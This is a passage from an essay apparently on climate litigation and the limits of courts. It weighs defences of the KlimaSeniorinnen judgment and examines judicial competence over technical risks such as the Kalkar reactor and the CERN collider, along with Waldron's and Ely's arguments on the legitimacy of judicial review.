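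Wewerinke-Singh, who intervened in the case, thinks the Court eased the separation-of-powers worry by not dictating an emissions target. She contrasts this with *Urgenda*, where the Dutch Supreme Court did set one. The Strasbourg judges said the issues were too complex for them to be detailed or prescriptive about the remedy, and that Switzerland was better placed to choose it (paragraph 657). Some lawyers therefore read the judgment as mainly procedural. Wewerinke-Singh also reports a blunter reply to Eicke, that courts must intervene because the political branches have failed. That failure is a good reason to want someone to act, but it doesn't show that a court should do it.

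The Court's later practice supports the claim of restraint. In an October 2025 case about Norwegian petroleum exploration licences, the judges examined how the authorities had reached their decision and found no breach of Article 8. They relied on Norway to assess the climate effects of any production, including emissions from burning the fuel, and to consult the public before approving it. This is close to the review of process that Eicke could have accepted.

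### Whether rulings slow governments down

Eicke predicted that litigation would distract governments and delay action. Winter replies that this is an empirical claim and that the evidence contradicts it. The Dutch and German legislatures implemented *Urgenda* and the German Constitutional Court's 2021 climate ruling, and he knows of no evidence that policymaking stopped anywhere while a case was pending. He adds that Eicke cannot say both that the Court interferes with democratic powers and that it has no effect.

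The last point is less of a contradiction than Winter thinks. A judgment can take up a parliament's time and narrow its choices without lowering emissions. His examples are more persuasive, but they come from two countries whose governments generally obey their courts, and they do not show how fast emissions would have fallen without the rulings. In both Germany and France, claimants who won climate cases have gone back to court, arguing that their governments still do too little.

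The majority examined Swiss law as it stood on 14 February 2024, the day it adopted the judgment, and took account of the Climate Act that voters had approved the year before (paragraph 556). This kept the ruling up to date, which answers the complaint that the Strasbourg Court judges laws that parliaments have already replaced. But it somewhat weakened subsidiarity, because the Swiss courts had finished with the case in 2020 and no Swiss court had considered the Act in these proceedings.

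### Fifty-nine judges out of sixty

Defenders also point to what other international judges did next. Between May 2024 and July 2025, three more courts gave advisory opinions on climate change:

- The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea replied in May 2024 to a request from a group of small island states. Its opinion drew on the duty to prevent marine pollution in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea.
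- The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, gave its opinion on human rights in the climate emergency in May 2025.
- The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, followed in July 2025 with a unanimous opinion on states' obligations. It called climate change "an urgent and existential threat".

All three courts relied on the IPCC's reports and described a duty of due diligence. The word "diligence" appears 84 times in the opinion of the International Court of Justice. Including the Strasbourg judges, sixty international judges have ruled on what states must do to limit climate change, and by the defenders' count all of them except Eicke agreed on the core legal issues.

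The count is less impressive than it sounds, because only seventeen of the sixty judges sat in KlimaSeniorinnen. The other 43 gave advisory opinions, which answer general legal questions. An advisory opinion involves no defendant and no claimant to admit or turn away, and it does not find that any state has broken the law. A judge can agree that states owe due diligence without agreeing that a court may rule that Switzerland's statute has a gap from 2025 to 2030. Eicke's objections are largely to that further step, and only the Strasbourg judges had to decide whether to take it. Their vote of sixteen to one is still lopsided, but it comes from a single court.

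The advisory opinions also rested on different texts. The law-of-the-sea tribunal was interpreting a treaty in which states had expressly promised to protect the marine environment, and Eicke's main complaint is that the European Convention contains no such promise. The courts also disagree about cross-border harm. Strasbourg has refused to hold states responsible to people abroad for the effects of their emissions, while the Inter-American Court, as Winter notes, extends a state's human rights duties to cross-border harm from activities it controls. The count of fifty-nine depends on defining the core issues to exclude that question.

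The count excludes national judges, who have divided on the point that Eicke raised. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law at Columbia University, which intervened in KlimaSeniorinnen, sorted their decisions into three groups for the European Court of Human Rights (paragraph 407). Some courts give governments little deference where inaction threatens human rights. Others review whether a policy is lawful but leave the ultimate target largely to the government. A third group say that they cannot dictate a standard, though they might grant a declaration. The High Court of England and Wales in 2021 and Spain's Supreme Court in 2023 both rejected climate claims partly because they feared exceeding their role. The agreement of the sixty judges is good evidence that Strasbourg did not invent the duty of due diligence on climate, but national decisions are better evidence on whether courts should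 police that duty, and they are mixed.

### Where the aim came from

The defence is weakest on the narrow margin states have in setting climate aims, because the majority justified it largely by commitments states had already made. The European Court of Human Rights cited their "accepted commitments to achieve carbon neutrality" (paragraph 543) and the treaties they had joined voluntarily (paragraph 456). The Court was partly holding the Swiss government to its own commitment, since Switzerland had told other states in 2021 that it would cut emissions by at least 50% by 2030, but its law contained no target for that year.

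Winter ends his defence with a test from *Baker v. Carr*, a 1962 United States Supreme Court case. Under that decision, one sign that a question belongs to politics is a lack of "judicially discoverable and manageable standards for resolving it". He believes the Strasbourg Court met the test. It could do so largely because governments had supplied the standard.

Governments can also take such a standard away. The United States, which is not a party to the European Convention, moved to leave the Paris Agreement for a second time in January 2025 and the underlying climate treaty a year later. If one European state did the same, the Strasbourg Court could still rely on the general consensus among the others, because the narrow margin of appreciation does not depend only on the defendant state's own promise. That consensus would be much weaker if a dozen states left.

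The judges would then have to argue from the danger itself. They began to do so in paragraph 546, where they said that states must aim to prevent warming that would do serious and irreversible harm to human rights. But they derived this duty from the climate treaties and the science together, and have not had to apply it without the treaties. Scientists can estimate how many more people will die in heatwaves at 2°C than at 1.5°C, but those estimates don't determine how much of that risk a country is entitled to run, or how much of the world's effort Switzerland owes. A court that answered those questions on its own authority would be open to nearly all of Eicke's objections. Anyone who used the judgment to sue over AI would face the same difficulty, because governments have not agreed on an equivalent of carbon neutrality for AI.

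## Can judges assess technical risk?

The Strasbourg Court could rule against Switzerland largely by reading documents, because governments had already accepted the science and agreed on the goal. Judges seldom have that help when a technology is new. They must decide whether a reactor or a physics experiment is dangerous enough for the law to require the state to act, often while experts disagree and sometimes before anyone has built it. Eicke's comparison with the UN's 21 experts suggests that judges will do this badly. Legal theorists developed a more general version of this doubt long before the climate cases, and courts have dealt with it in practice since the nuclear power disputes of the 1970s.

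### Paintings, spider webs and railway crossings

The American legal philosopher Lon L. Fuller gave the best-known version of this doubt in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978). Fuller starts from how people take part in decisions. Voters vote and traders bargain, and neither has to justify the result. In court, the people affected present evidence and reasoned arguments to a judge, who must listen and reach a decision that stands up to reason. Fuller judges whether a task suits a court by asking whether this kind of participation would still be meaningful.

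Lon Fuller thought that a party's right to present evidence and arguments in court would mean little if the problem was polycentric, a word he took from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. One of his examples is a wealthy New Yorker named Timken, who left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without specifying who should get which. A museum that gets the Renoir may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so neither side can sensibly argue about any painting on its own.

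Setting prices is much harder. If courts fixed every price in an economy, a rise in the price of aluminium would change the demand for dozens of kinds of steel and plastic, and so their proper prices too. Fuller objects both that many people would be affected and that the judge could not know whom to hear before deciding the case, because a rise of three cents a pound would have different repercussions from a rise of four cents and might affect different people. He compares this to a spider web. Pulling twice as hard on one strand does not double the tension everywhere else, and if a weak strand snaps, the whole pattern changes.

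In Fuller's safety example, a court holds that a railway was negligent because it had not built an underpass at a crossing where someone was killed. If the crossing is like all the others on the line, the company must now build underpasses at every one. Suppose that every four underpasses prevent one death over their lifetime, and that blasting accidents kill one worker for every three underpasses built. (These numbers are invented, but Fuller makes the same point without any.) On a line with 120 crossings, the ruling would prevent 30 deaths and cause 40. Neither the victim's family nor the railway had much reason to bring evidence about blasting at the other 119 crossings, and the workers who would die there were not represented in the case.

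A court-ordered cap on a dangerous activity can go wrong in the same way. If a court ordered a nuclear power station to run at 90% of its capacity, a gas plant might run for longer. If it ordered 50%, the grid might also need an old coal plant, and the smoke would harm people in another town who had no part in the case. Fuller thought that the only methods suited to problems like this are direction by a manager with authority over the whole and bargaining among the people concerned.

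Lawyers who cite Fuller sometimes forget he conceded that almost every case has polycentric elements and that the difference is one of degree. He also thought that courts could handle much complexity if they were free to reformulate their precedents as new problems emerged. The legal scholar Jeff King builds on this concession in *Judging Social Rights*. Courts regularly settle highly polycentric questions in tax and competition law, and few people think they should stop. A ruling that a company car is taxable pay, for instance, changes what employers offer, what carmakers sell and how much the government must raise from everyone else. King still treats polycentricity as one of four grounds for judicial restraint, along with democratic legitimacy, expertise and flexibility, and he recommends that courts move in small steps.

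The comparison with tax and competition law is limited. A judge in a merger case applies a detailed statutory test, which the legislature can amend if the ruling turns out badly. A judge who applies a constitutional right to life to a new kind of reactor has no such test, and parliament may be unable to reverse the result. King's argument therefore refutes the idea that complexity alone should keep a question out of court, but it gives less reason for confidence in how judges would assess new technologies.

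The difficulty also depends on what the claimant wants. A judge choosing between a fuel tax and a ban on oil heating has to weigh many interconnected effects at once. A judge has far fewer to weigh when finding that a government has never measured a danger, since the remedy requires only a study and some officials' time.

### Judges compared with officials

A judge who handles a technical question badly may still handle it better than anyone else would. In *Interpretation and Institutions*, Vermeule and Sunstein (2003) complained that theorists from Jeremy Bentham to Ronald Dworkin had neglected such comparisons. They wanted to know how actual judges would use a proposed method of interpretation and what side effects it would have on other institutions.

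Adrian Vermeule has taken the idea furthest, mostly to argue against the courts. *From First-Best to Least-Worst* (Goradia, 2025) explains that he thinks judges have too little time and information and make many mistakes. In his view, looking beyond a statute's text for its purpose has enormous drawbacks and only conjectural benefits. He would have judges follow the plain text and, where it is ambiguous, accept the reading of the agency that administers it. He accepts some startling results, including that the US Supreme Court was wrong to hold racial segregation in schools unlawful in 1954.

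Goradia adopts Vermeule's method and comes to the opposite conclusion. If we assess judges with all their faults, we must assess officials the same way, and officials have little incentive to enforce limits on their own power when doing so would hurt them politically. Judges have this problem to a lesser extent. Goradia is writing about how officials read statutes, but the point applies equally to how they estimate danger. A ministry that has promoted a reactor for ten years is badly placed to conclude that the reactor should close. The incentive is probably worse when the state has failed to act, because a government that finds a serious danger then has to pay to deal with it.

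A specialist agency will usually estimate the probability of an accident better than a court can, but a court will often be better at noticing that the agency had reasons not to investigate. Courts and agencies should therefore be compared task by task rather than across the whole subject. German judges had to make this comparison in the 1970s when considering a reactor that did not yet exist.

### The fast breeder at Kalkar

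On 18 December 1972 the German authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a nuclear power station at Kalkar. Its reactor was to be a fast breeder, which can produce more plutonium than it consumes. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. A local court dismissed the claim, but the higher administrative court in Münster was alarmed by the possible effects of a plutonium industry on public safety and civil liberties. In OVG Muenster's *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1977), the judges found that the Act violated the separation of powers and parliamentary democracy by letting officials license fast breeders. They wanted parliament to decide the question itself, and referred the Act to Germany's Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht.

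In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Bundesverfassungsgericht agreed that only the legislature may decide whether the country uses nuclear power, because the decision affects citizens' freedom and living conditions so widely. But the court held that the legislature had already decided by passing the Atomic Energy Act, which also covered fast breeder reactors. Parliament did not have to declare that it accepted whatever risks might follow.

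The judges refused to form their own view of the danger. They saw little use in taking evidence, because the Münster court's fears depended mainly on very general political developments. Only the future would show whether breeder technology was useful or harmful. Until then the responsibility lay with parliament and the government, since "legal criteria for such decisions do not exist".

The judges attached duties to this deference. Every organ of the state must make every effort to recognise possible dangers in time, and new developments may oblige the legislature to re-examine its original decision. The Act already demanded "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The judges praised this wording, which the farmer's side considered vague, because a rule tied to scientific knowledge becomes stricter as scientists learn more. They read the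 Act as requiring that the worse an accident's consequences would be, the less likely it must be. They accepted a residual risk that nobody could exclude with certainty, and left the executive to decide how much of it to accept because it can adjust safety measures faster than parliament can.

The duty to re-examine becomes a duty to act when the political bodies themselves judge that the danger has become probable, so a legislature that avoids looking closely is unlikely to be bound to act.

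In this case the German parliament did reconsider. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982), a report by a parliamentary commission, contained a recommendation on starting up the Kalkar reactor and a separate one from a dissenting minority. The builders finished the plant in 1985. By then, according to the project history *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, the party governing North Rhine-Westphalia wanted to give up nuclear power, and the plant never obtained its operating licence. The project ended in March 1991. Politicians had stopped the reactor after judges declined to do so, and because it never ran, nobody found out whether the judges in Münster had been right to worry.

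In a later case about genetic engineering, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Headnotes to the judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010* (2010) state that the legislature has a particular duty of care because science cannot yet settle the long-term consequences. The court linked this duty to the constitution's clause on protecting natural resources for future generations. It had left Kalkar to the legislature because of scientific uncertainty, and it now also treated uncertainty as a reason to expect more of the legislature.

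### Nuclear waste and two Swiss reactors

*Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) concerned the risk that radiation would leak from buried nuclear waste over thousands of years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US agency that licenses reactors, had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored waste would release nothing harmful. This was a prediction, since no permanent storage site existed. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the assumption hid uncertainty from the people deciding whether to license each plant, and a federal appeals court agreed.

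The US Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where judges should be at their most deferential. The environmental statute required the Commission to consider and disclose the effects of its decisions, but did not dictate the result. The Commission had acknowledged the uncertainties, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and offset it with deliberately pessimistic assumptions elsewhere, such as that certain gases would escape from the fuel before burial. The justices could check all this without knowing any geology. The United States still has no permanent store for spent fuel from its power stations, so the prediction has not been tested in practice.

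O'Connor's reasoning is harder to apply to a government that has done nothing, because she deferred to an assessment that an expert agency had made. If no agency has studied the danger, a court has no expert judgement to defer to, and it has a better reason to demand one.

The Strasbourg Court went much further in two cases about Swiss nuclear plants. In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), people living within a few kilometres of the Mühleberg power station opposed an extension of its operating licence, arguing that the plant had serious construction defects. The Federal Council rejected their objections, and Swiss law gave them no appeal to a court. They complained in Strasbourg that this breached their right of access to a court under Article 6. The Grand Chamber held, by twelve votes to eight, that Article 6 did not apply because the residents had not shown that the plant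 exposed them personally to a danger that was serious, specific and, above all, imminent.

The European Court of Human Rights reached the same result by twelve votes to five in *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), a case about the Beznau nuclear plant. The majority thought the residents were really trying to transfer the final decision on running nuclear plants from the government to the courts. It held that how best to regulate nuclear power was a policy decision for each state to take through its democratic processes.

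These are the least convincing decisions in this group. The residents wanted an independent tribunal to examine the evidence of danger, and the Court turned them away because they had not proved the danger first. The dissenters in Mühleberg asked whether local people had to be exposed to radiation before they could go to court. The majority in Beznau also treated two separate questions as one. Whether Switzerland should have nuclear power is plainly political, but whether a particular plant meets existing safety law is an ordinary legal question with difficult facts. In Mühleberg, the judges had acknowledged that the Federal Council's decision was more like a judicial act than a general policy choice. In KlimaSeniorinnen, the Court kept the strict rule for individuals and avoided it only by granting the association standing.

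### A complaint about the end of the world

The Large Hadron Collider is a ring-shaped particle accelerator, 27 kilometres around, under the Swiss-French border. It belongs to CERN, the European particle physics organisation, and smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier accelerator. According to one theory of gravity, the collisions might create microscopic black holes. Most physicists thought that any such black hole would vanish at once, but a few critics feared that one might last, grow and swallow the Earth.

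*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) describes how judges disposed of the early suits over CERN's Large Hadron Collider without deciding whether the fear that it could create a dangerous black hole was justified. CERN has legal immunity in its host countries. In Hawaii, Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed a suit against the US government because the government's part in the project was too small to give her jurisdiction, though she wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". The Strasbourg Court received a request to halt the collider in 2008 and rejected it in a brief email that gave no reasons.

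Because CERN has legal immunity, a German citizen living in Zurich instead sued Germany, one of its member states. She wanted the German government to use its position in CERN to keep the collider at energies that older machines had already used safely. She argued that, in the worst case, the planet had less than five years left. The administrative courts denied her request, and on 18 February 2010 the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) declined to take up her complaint.

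The judges' general principles sound rather favourable to her. The greater the potential harm, the less probable it has to be before the state must act (paragraph 12). Scientists must have ruled out an apocalyptic outcome for all practical purposes (paragraph 12). If they discuss a comprehensible way such a disaster could happen, or cannot fully exclude one, the state must take suitable precautions, or stop contributing to the risk if it is doing so (paragraph 13).

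According to the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the claimant lost because she could not explain coherently how the disaster would happen. Most of the physicists who had studied the question thought that the disaster scenarios had been refuted, while the minority claimed only that nobody had yet disproved them (paragraph 21). Some of her arguments relied on ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which by her own account nobody had published or even worked out in outline (paragraph 24). The judges worried that if the state had to disprove every warning by experiment, anyone could stop a research project by inventing a disaster to fit it (paragraph 25). The size of the alleged harm could not make up for the missing explanation. They pointed out that in the Kalkar case nobody had doubted that radioactivity was deadly, and the dispute was about whether engineers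 could contain it (paragraph 26).

The judges still required the government to exhaust the available sources of knowledge, obtain an expert risk analysis (paragraph 14) and consider every tenable scientific view, though it did not have to follow each one (paragraph 20). They found that it had met these requirements. *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert, 2008), written by a physicist in Parliament's research service, also covered whether black holes from the collider might be dangerous.

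The result is hard to dispute. But the judges relied heavily on what most of the relevant scientists thought, and in this case those scientists had a stake in the answer.

### How a judge might test the physicists

Johnson, writing shortly before the German ruling, sees the experts' personal stake in the outcome as the central difficulty. Nearly every qualified witness feared either for their career or for the planet. US judges screen expert evidence partly by asking whether other scientists generally accept it, but general acceptance among particle physicists proves little if the complaint is that particle physicists have misjudged their own experiment. Judges also ask whether a theory can be tested, but the critics' theory could be confirmed only if the experiment destroyed the planet.

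Weighing costs against benefits does not help either. Richard Posner, an American judge and scholar, had tried it for an earlier collider on Long Island. He took the research benefit, subtracted the cost of the machine, and subtracted the probability of a disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause. Posner admitted that his figure for the yearly benefit was arbitrary, so Johnson redid the calculation with other, equally plausible figures.

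| | Posner | Johnson |
|---|---|---|
| Research benefit over ten years | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Cost of building and running | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Chance of disaster over ten years | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Loss if it happens | $500 trillion | $180 trillion |
| Expected loss | $0.5 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Net benefit | −$0.1 billion | +$1.1 billion |

Small changes to the guesses changed the result from a waste of money to a bargain. Treating human extinction as an infinite loss makes the problem worse, because any probability of extinction above zero then rules out the experiment.

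Johnson proposes that judges examine the people involved and the structure of their argument, not the physics. When the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators blamed NASA's organisational culture as much as the foam that struck the shuttle. A judge can ask how new the underlying theory is, how many assumptions the safety case rests on, whether staff felt free to raise doubts, and who would lose if the project stopped. Courts are fairly well equipped for this because they can order people to hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

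A judge assessing the risk from CERN's Large Hadron Collider could have examined the history of the safety arguments. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future would be powerful enough to make black holes, but two years later theorists showed that this one might be. The 2003 safety case relied on black holes evaporating. CERN stopped relying on this after a pioneer of the theory questioned it in 2004. By 2008 the argument was that some black holes would grow too slowly to matter, and that the survival of eight white dwarf stars ruled out the dangerous kinds. The physicist Adrian Kent had also found errors in the safety papers for the Long Island collider. One team had calculated an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 for the chance of destroying the Earth, on one set of assumptions, and described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

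A later court in North Rhine-Westphalia nevertheless cited CERN's 2003 and 2008 reports together as showing that a hazard was impossible, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*. A judge using Johnson's method would at least have asked why CERN changed its argument between the two reports.

To show why this matters, Johnson borrows a formula from Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then at the University of Oxford. An expert who puts a risk at one in a billion is really giving the risk on the assumption that the expert's argument is sound. The full probability is:

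P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Ord and his colleagues cite evidence that journals retract more than 6.3 of every 100,000 papers in a large medical database. If that is the chance that the safety paper is flawed, and a flawed paper leaves a one in a thousand chance of disaster, the second half of the formula comes to about 6 in 100 million, roughly sixty times the expert's estimate.

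The figure of one in a thousand is made up. A judge who studies CERN's culture and its changing arguments may well conclude that the safety paper is less reliable than it looks. But that does not show how likely a disaster is if the paper is wrong, since a machine can be safe even when the arguments for its safety are bad. The method therefore justifies ordering an independent assessment better than it justifies ordering the machine switched off. Johnson did not say whether a court should stop the collider. It has run since 2010 without harm, but that does not settle much because Johnson also thought a disaster unlikely.

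### Foreign interference online

*Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025) resembles a possible AI case more closely, because it concerned state inaction against the misuse of a fairly new technology. Three former members of the British parliament complained that the government had violated the Convention's right to free elections by failing to properly investigate Russian interference in elections, including online disinformation, or to protect voters from it. Their evidence included a 2020 report by parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which criticised the government for not looking for evidence of interference in the 2016 Brexit referendum.

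The Strasbourg Court found no violation. The judges took the threat seriously and accepted that a state might have to act against it, but they gave the government a wide margin of appreciation in choosing how. Disinformation's effect on voters and election results is hard to measure, states had not agreed on what to do about it, and strong measures might restrict legitimate political speech. The United Kingdom had also responded with parliamentary inquiries and new laws on elections, online safety and national security. The Court found that any shortcomings were not serious enough to impair the essence of the right.

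So the judges looked at whether the state had responded, rather than estimating how much interference there had been or how many votes it had changed. This avoided a question they could not have answered well, but a government can pass such a test by doing rather little. The new laws dated from 2022 and 2023, after the elections that had worried the applicants. The test is also much less demanding than the one in KlimaSeniorinnen.

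### What judges insisted on anyway

None of the highest courts to rule in these disputes put its own figure on a contested risk. Other courts have sometimes come closer. Johnson cites an American case from 1946, *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.*, in which a railway sought an order to stop a mine from removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above its track. Each side called the same number of experts. The trial judge refused the order, reasoning that a landslide was unlikely to happen just as a train was passing. The appeal court reversed, saying that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

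Taken literally, that rule would also have stopped the trains. But the appeal judges had an easier task than a court dealing with a new technology, because the case involved one mine and one hillside, everybody understood how landslides happen, and the remedy was to leave the coal where it was. They also decided the case without calculating the odds, holding that low odds did not make the risk acceptable when a trainload of people could die.

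In the reactor and collider cases, judges let others estimate the risk but often set requirements for how the decision was made. The German judges required parliament, not a licensing office, to decide whether to have nuclear power at all. They and the US Supreme Court also expected officials to apply the law already in force, and expected an expert body to have assessed the danger and been open about what it did not know. The Strasbourg Court's 2025 ruling on Norwegian oil exploration repeats this requirement for expert assessment. In *Kalkar*, the judges accepted that agencies and courts would have to work out case by case what "existing scientific knowledge" required of a reactor. A judge can do that with expert help and without deciding whether nuclear power is a good idea. The two Swiss nuclear cases are the exception, because the Strasbourg Court did not even require Switzerland to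 provide a court that could check compliance.

The competence objection is therefore strong when a judge wants to decide how large a risk is or how much of it a country should accept, but much weaker when a judge finds that nobody has assessed the risk or that officials have ignored a safety rule.

The requirement that parliament decide is the hardest to apply to inaction. In *Kalkar*, officials needed parliament's authority before they could license a reactor. A government that leaves a new technology alone exercises no power that parliament must authorise. To make parliament decide in that situation, a court must first find a duty to legislate, which technical expertise cannot establish.

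## Do judges have the right to decide?

In July 2025 Justice Michael Wigney of the Federal Court of Australia decided *Pabai v Commonwealth*, a claim by two community leaders from the Torres Strait, where the sea is gradually flooding low-lying islands. They argued that the Australian government owed the islanders a duty of care and had breached it by setting weak climate targets. The judge accepted much of their scientific evidence and found that the government had given no real consideration to the best available science when it set its targets in 2015, 2020 and 2021. But he dismissed the claim because setting a national target was core government policy, and Australian negligence law imposes no duty of care over such policy. He held that people who wanted a stricter target had to seek it through politics.

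Wigney's reasoning illustrates the objection from legitimacy. He understood the evidence well enough to criticise the government, but thought the law gave him no authority to act on it.

### Waldron's losing citizen

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) makes the best-known modern argument for leaving such questions to elected bodies. He argues that when citizens disagree about what their rights require, the legislature should have the last word. Part of his argument is that there is no reason to think courts protect rights better than parliaments do, since judges spend much of their effort on precedents and the wording of old texts. In the 1960s the British parliament seriously debated abortion, homosexuality and the death penalty, and liberalised the law on all three without a court requiring it to.

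In his argument about legitimacy, he imagines a citizen on the losing side. Suppose parliament decides to close the country's coal plants by 2040, but she believes that the right to life requires closing them by 2030. She asks why some five hundred legislators should decide this for her, and why the ones who agreed with her didn't get more weight. Parliament can reasonably answer that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing the legislators, and that majority voting among them treats both sides equally.

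The answer is much weaker if nine judges make the decision. Elected politicians may have appointed them, but voters cannot remove them. Judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote, sometimes by five to four. Waldron thinks majority voting is fair among people who each have a claim to an equal say, and that judges have no such claim because they represent nobody. On this view, the sixteen-to-one vote in KlimaSeniorinnen gave the judgment no more democratic authority than a nine-to-eight vote would have.

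In his view, a bill of rights doesn't justify letting judges decide, because its broad wording is relevant to the dispute but doesn't settle it. Two people can care equally about private and family life and still disagree about how much warming Article 8 allows.

Waldron, however, attacks only "strong" judicial review, in which a court can refuse to apply a statute. British judges have a weaker power. They can declare a statute incompatible with the Convention, but it stays in force. Waldron also leaves aside review of the executive, since almost everyone accepts that officials must obey the law. His argument therefore does not apply to a court that holds a ministry to an existing climate statute. KlimaSeniorinnen is a mixed case because the Strasbourg Court cannot strike down a Swiss law, but its judgments bind Switzerland, and the Swiss parliament cannot respond by amending the Convention.

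### Whether his assumptions fit slow dangers

Waldron assumes a society whose democratic institutions and courts are both in reasonably good order. He also assumes that most of its people take rights seriously and that they disagree in good faith about what those rights are. He accepts that his argument against judicial review may fail if one of these assumptions does, though it doesn't follow that judges should take over. The courts in the European climate cases mostly work well enough to meet his assumption about courts. The other three assumptions are more doubtful when a danger develops over decades.

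Waldron asks only for reasonably fair elections and expects a society to correct serious inequalities of representation. But his answer to the losing citizen was that she had an equal say. That isn't true of a person who will be born in 2060 and live with today's emissions, and no electoral reform would make it true. A country can lower the voting age, or appoint an official to speak for later generations, as Wales has done. Either reform gives more influence to living people, who may or may not use it on behalf of later generations.

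In discussing whether people take rights seriously, Waldron distinguishes those who lose a vote from those whose rights are at stake in it. He worries about tyranny when these are the same people, which he thinks is rare. Many men, for instance, support abortion rights that many women oppose. Climate politics partly fits this pattern. *Instruments of Climate Mitigation and Energy Transition* (Lavrysen, De Sadeleer and Schoukens 2026), a report on Belgian climate law, cites a government survey of April 2026 in which 78% of people wanted urgent action on climate change. More than eight in ten wanted the country to keep up its current pace or go faster. Yet in the elections of June 2024, the green parties had lost votes and conservative parties had gained them. Many Belgians sympathise with later generations but also have energy bills to pay, and Waldron could reasonably call the result ordinary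 politics.

Much of the disagreement is also in good faith, such as over whether a rich country's share of the remaining emissions should be proportional to its population or smaller. But a government that misses its own target is not defending a different view of anyone's rights. In *Tackling the Climate Crisis with Counter-majoritarian Instruments* (2021), Christina Eckes, a professor of European law at the University of Amsterdam, gives an example from the Dutch *Urgenda* case. The state accepted that postponing cuts meant larger cuts later, but when the judges asked how it would make them, it said only that there were "certainly possibilities".

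Inaction is a further problem for Waldron because his argument defends majority decisions, so it protects a considered refusal to act much better than it protects neglect. If parliament has never considered a danger, a court that requires it to do so overrides nobody's vote. But when parliament has debated and rejected a bill, its inaction is itself a majority decision. Swiss voters made such a decision in June 2021, but nobody voted specifically to have no target for 2025 to 2030.

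### Courts as referees

The American constitutional scholar John Hart Ely tried to reconcile judicial review with democracy in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He wanted judges to act like referees, stepping in when one team gains an unfair advantage, not because the wrong team has scored. In his theory, politics malfunctions when those in power block the channels through which others could replace them, or when a majority lets everyone vote but keeps disadvantaging a minority out of hostility or prejudice. Judges may then intervene, but they should repair the process and leave policy to elected politicians.

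*Baker v. Carr* (1962), from which Winter took his test of justiciability, fits this theory well because it concerned state inaction that the people harmed could not easily correct by voting. Tennessee's legislature had not redrawn its electoral districts since 1901, although people had been moving to the cities, so a rural vote often counted for far more than an urban one. The legislators owed their seats to the old map and had little reason to change it. The US Supreme Court allowed voters to challenge the map in court.

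Waldron accepts a limited version of Ely's theory. He finds judicial review most plausible where there is prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities", a phrase from the 1938 Supreme Court footnote on which Ely based the theory. Even then, Waldron argues, review helps only if the judges are less prejudiced than the legislators.

Ely's theory could be extended to future people, who cannot vote, lobby or threaten to support the opposition. Eckes argues in her 2021 article that climate politics overrepresents polluters. The costs of cutting emissions fall first on adults and businesses with political influence today, while the worst harm falls on children, later generations and people in poorer countries. Germany's Constitutional Court said that year that short intervals between elections make it hard to pursue long-term ecological interests. The Strasbourg judges relied on similar reasoning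 in paragraph 420 of KlimaSeniorinnen.

Future people's lack of a vote is harder to remedy than the unequal districts in *Baker*. After that case, states could redraw their districts, and the new legislatures could then decide policy for themselves, but nobody can give a vote to the people of 2090. A judge who wants to help them must either decide what they are owed, which is the kind of choice Ely did not want judges to make, or make it harder for today's politicians to ignore them.

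Ireland's Supreme Court took the more modest course in 2020. A statute required the government to draw up a plan for cutting emissions. The plan aimed for deep cuts by 2050 but let emissions rise at first, and it did not specify how the country would reach the goal. The judges held that the plan was too vague to satisfy the statute, partly because the public had to be able to hold the government to account. Ely would probably have liked this ruling, because it gave voters better information and left the policy to politicians. But it helped future people only if today's voters cared about them.

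### Losers who cannot vote

Almost every policy has losers who cannot vote. A government that borrows to pay pensions leaves part of the bill to today's children. Cuts to nursery education harm three-year-olds, and tariffs harm foreign workers. If lacking a vote were enough to justify judicial control, judges would end up supervising the budget, the schools and foreign trade, leaving parliament little to decide. Waldron quotes the legal scholar Mark Tushnet on the need to distinguish "mere losers" from minorities who cannot protect themselves in politics. Losing repeatedly is not enough either, since American Bolsheviks, Waldron remarks, always lose and have no claim to special protection from judges as a result.

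Future people also have interests on both sides of most questions. They would gain from a cooler climate, and perhaps from the wealth that cheap energy creates today. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases could cite their interests as a reason not to regulate it. A judge who speaks for future people still has to choose which of their interests comes first, and they cannot correct the judge if that choice is wrong.

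Defenders can limit the argument to irreversible harm. This covers carbon dioxide emissions and excludes much ordinary policy, such as taxes and nursery budgets, which a future parliament can change. But climate change is not the only source of irreversible harm, since species extinction is also permanent and some children who miss early schooling never catch up.

Future people don't fit the idea of an insular minority very well. Waldron calls a minority insular when it shares too few interests with others to form alliances. The next generation has allies in its parents and grandparents. People who will live in 2200 have much weaker allies, but judges also know much less about what those people will need.

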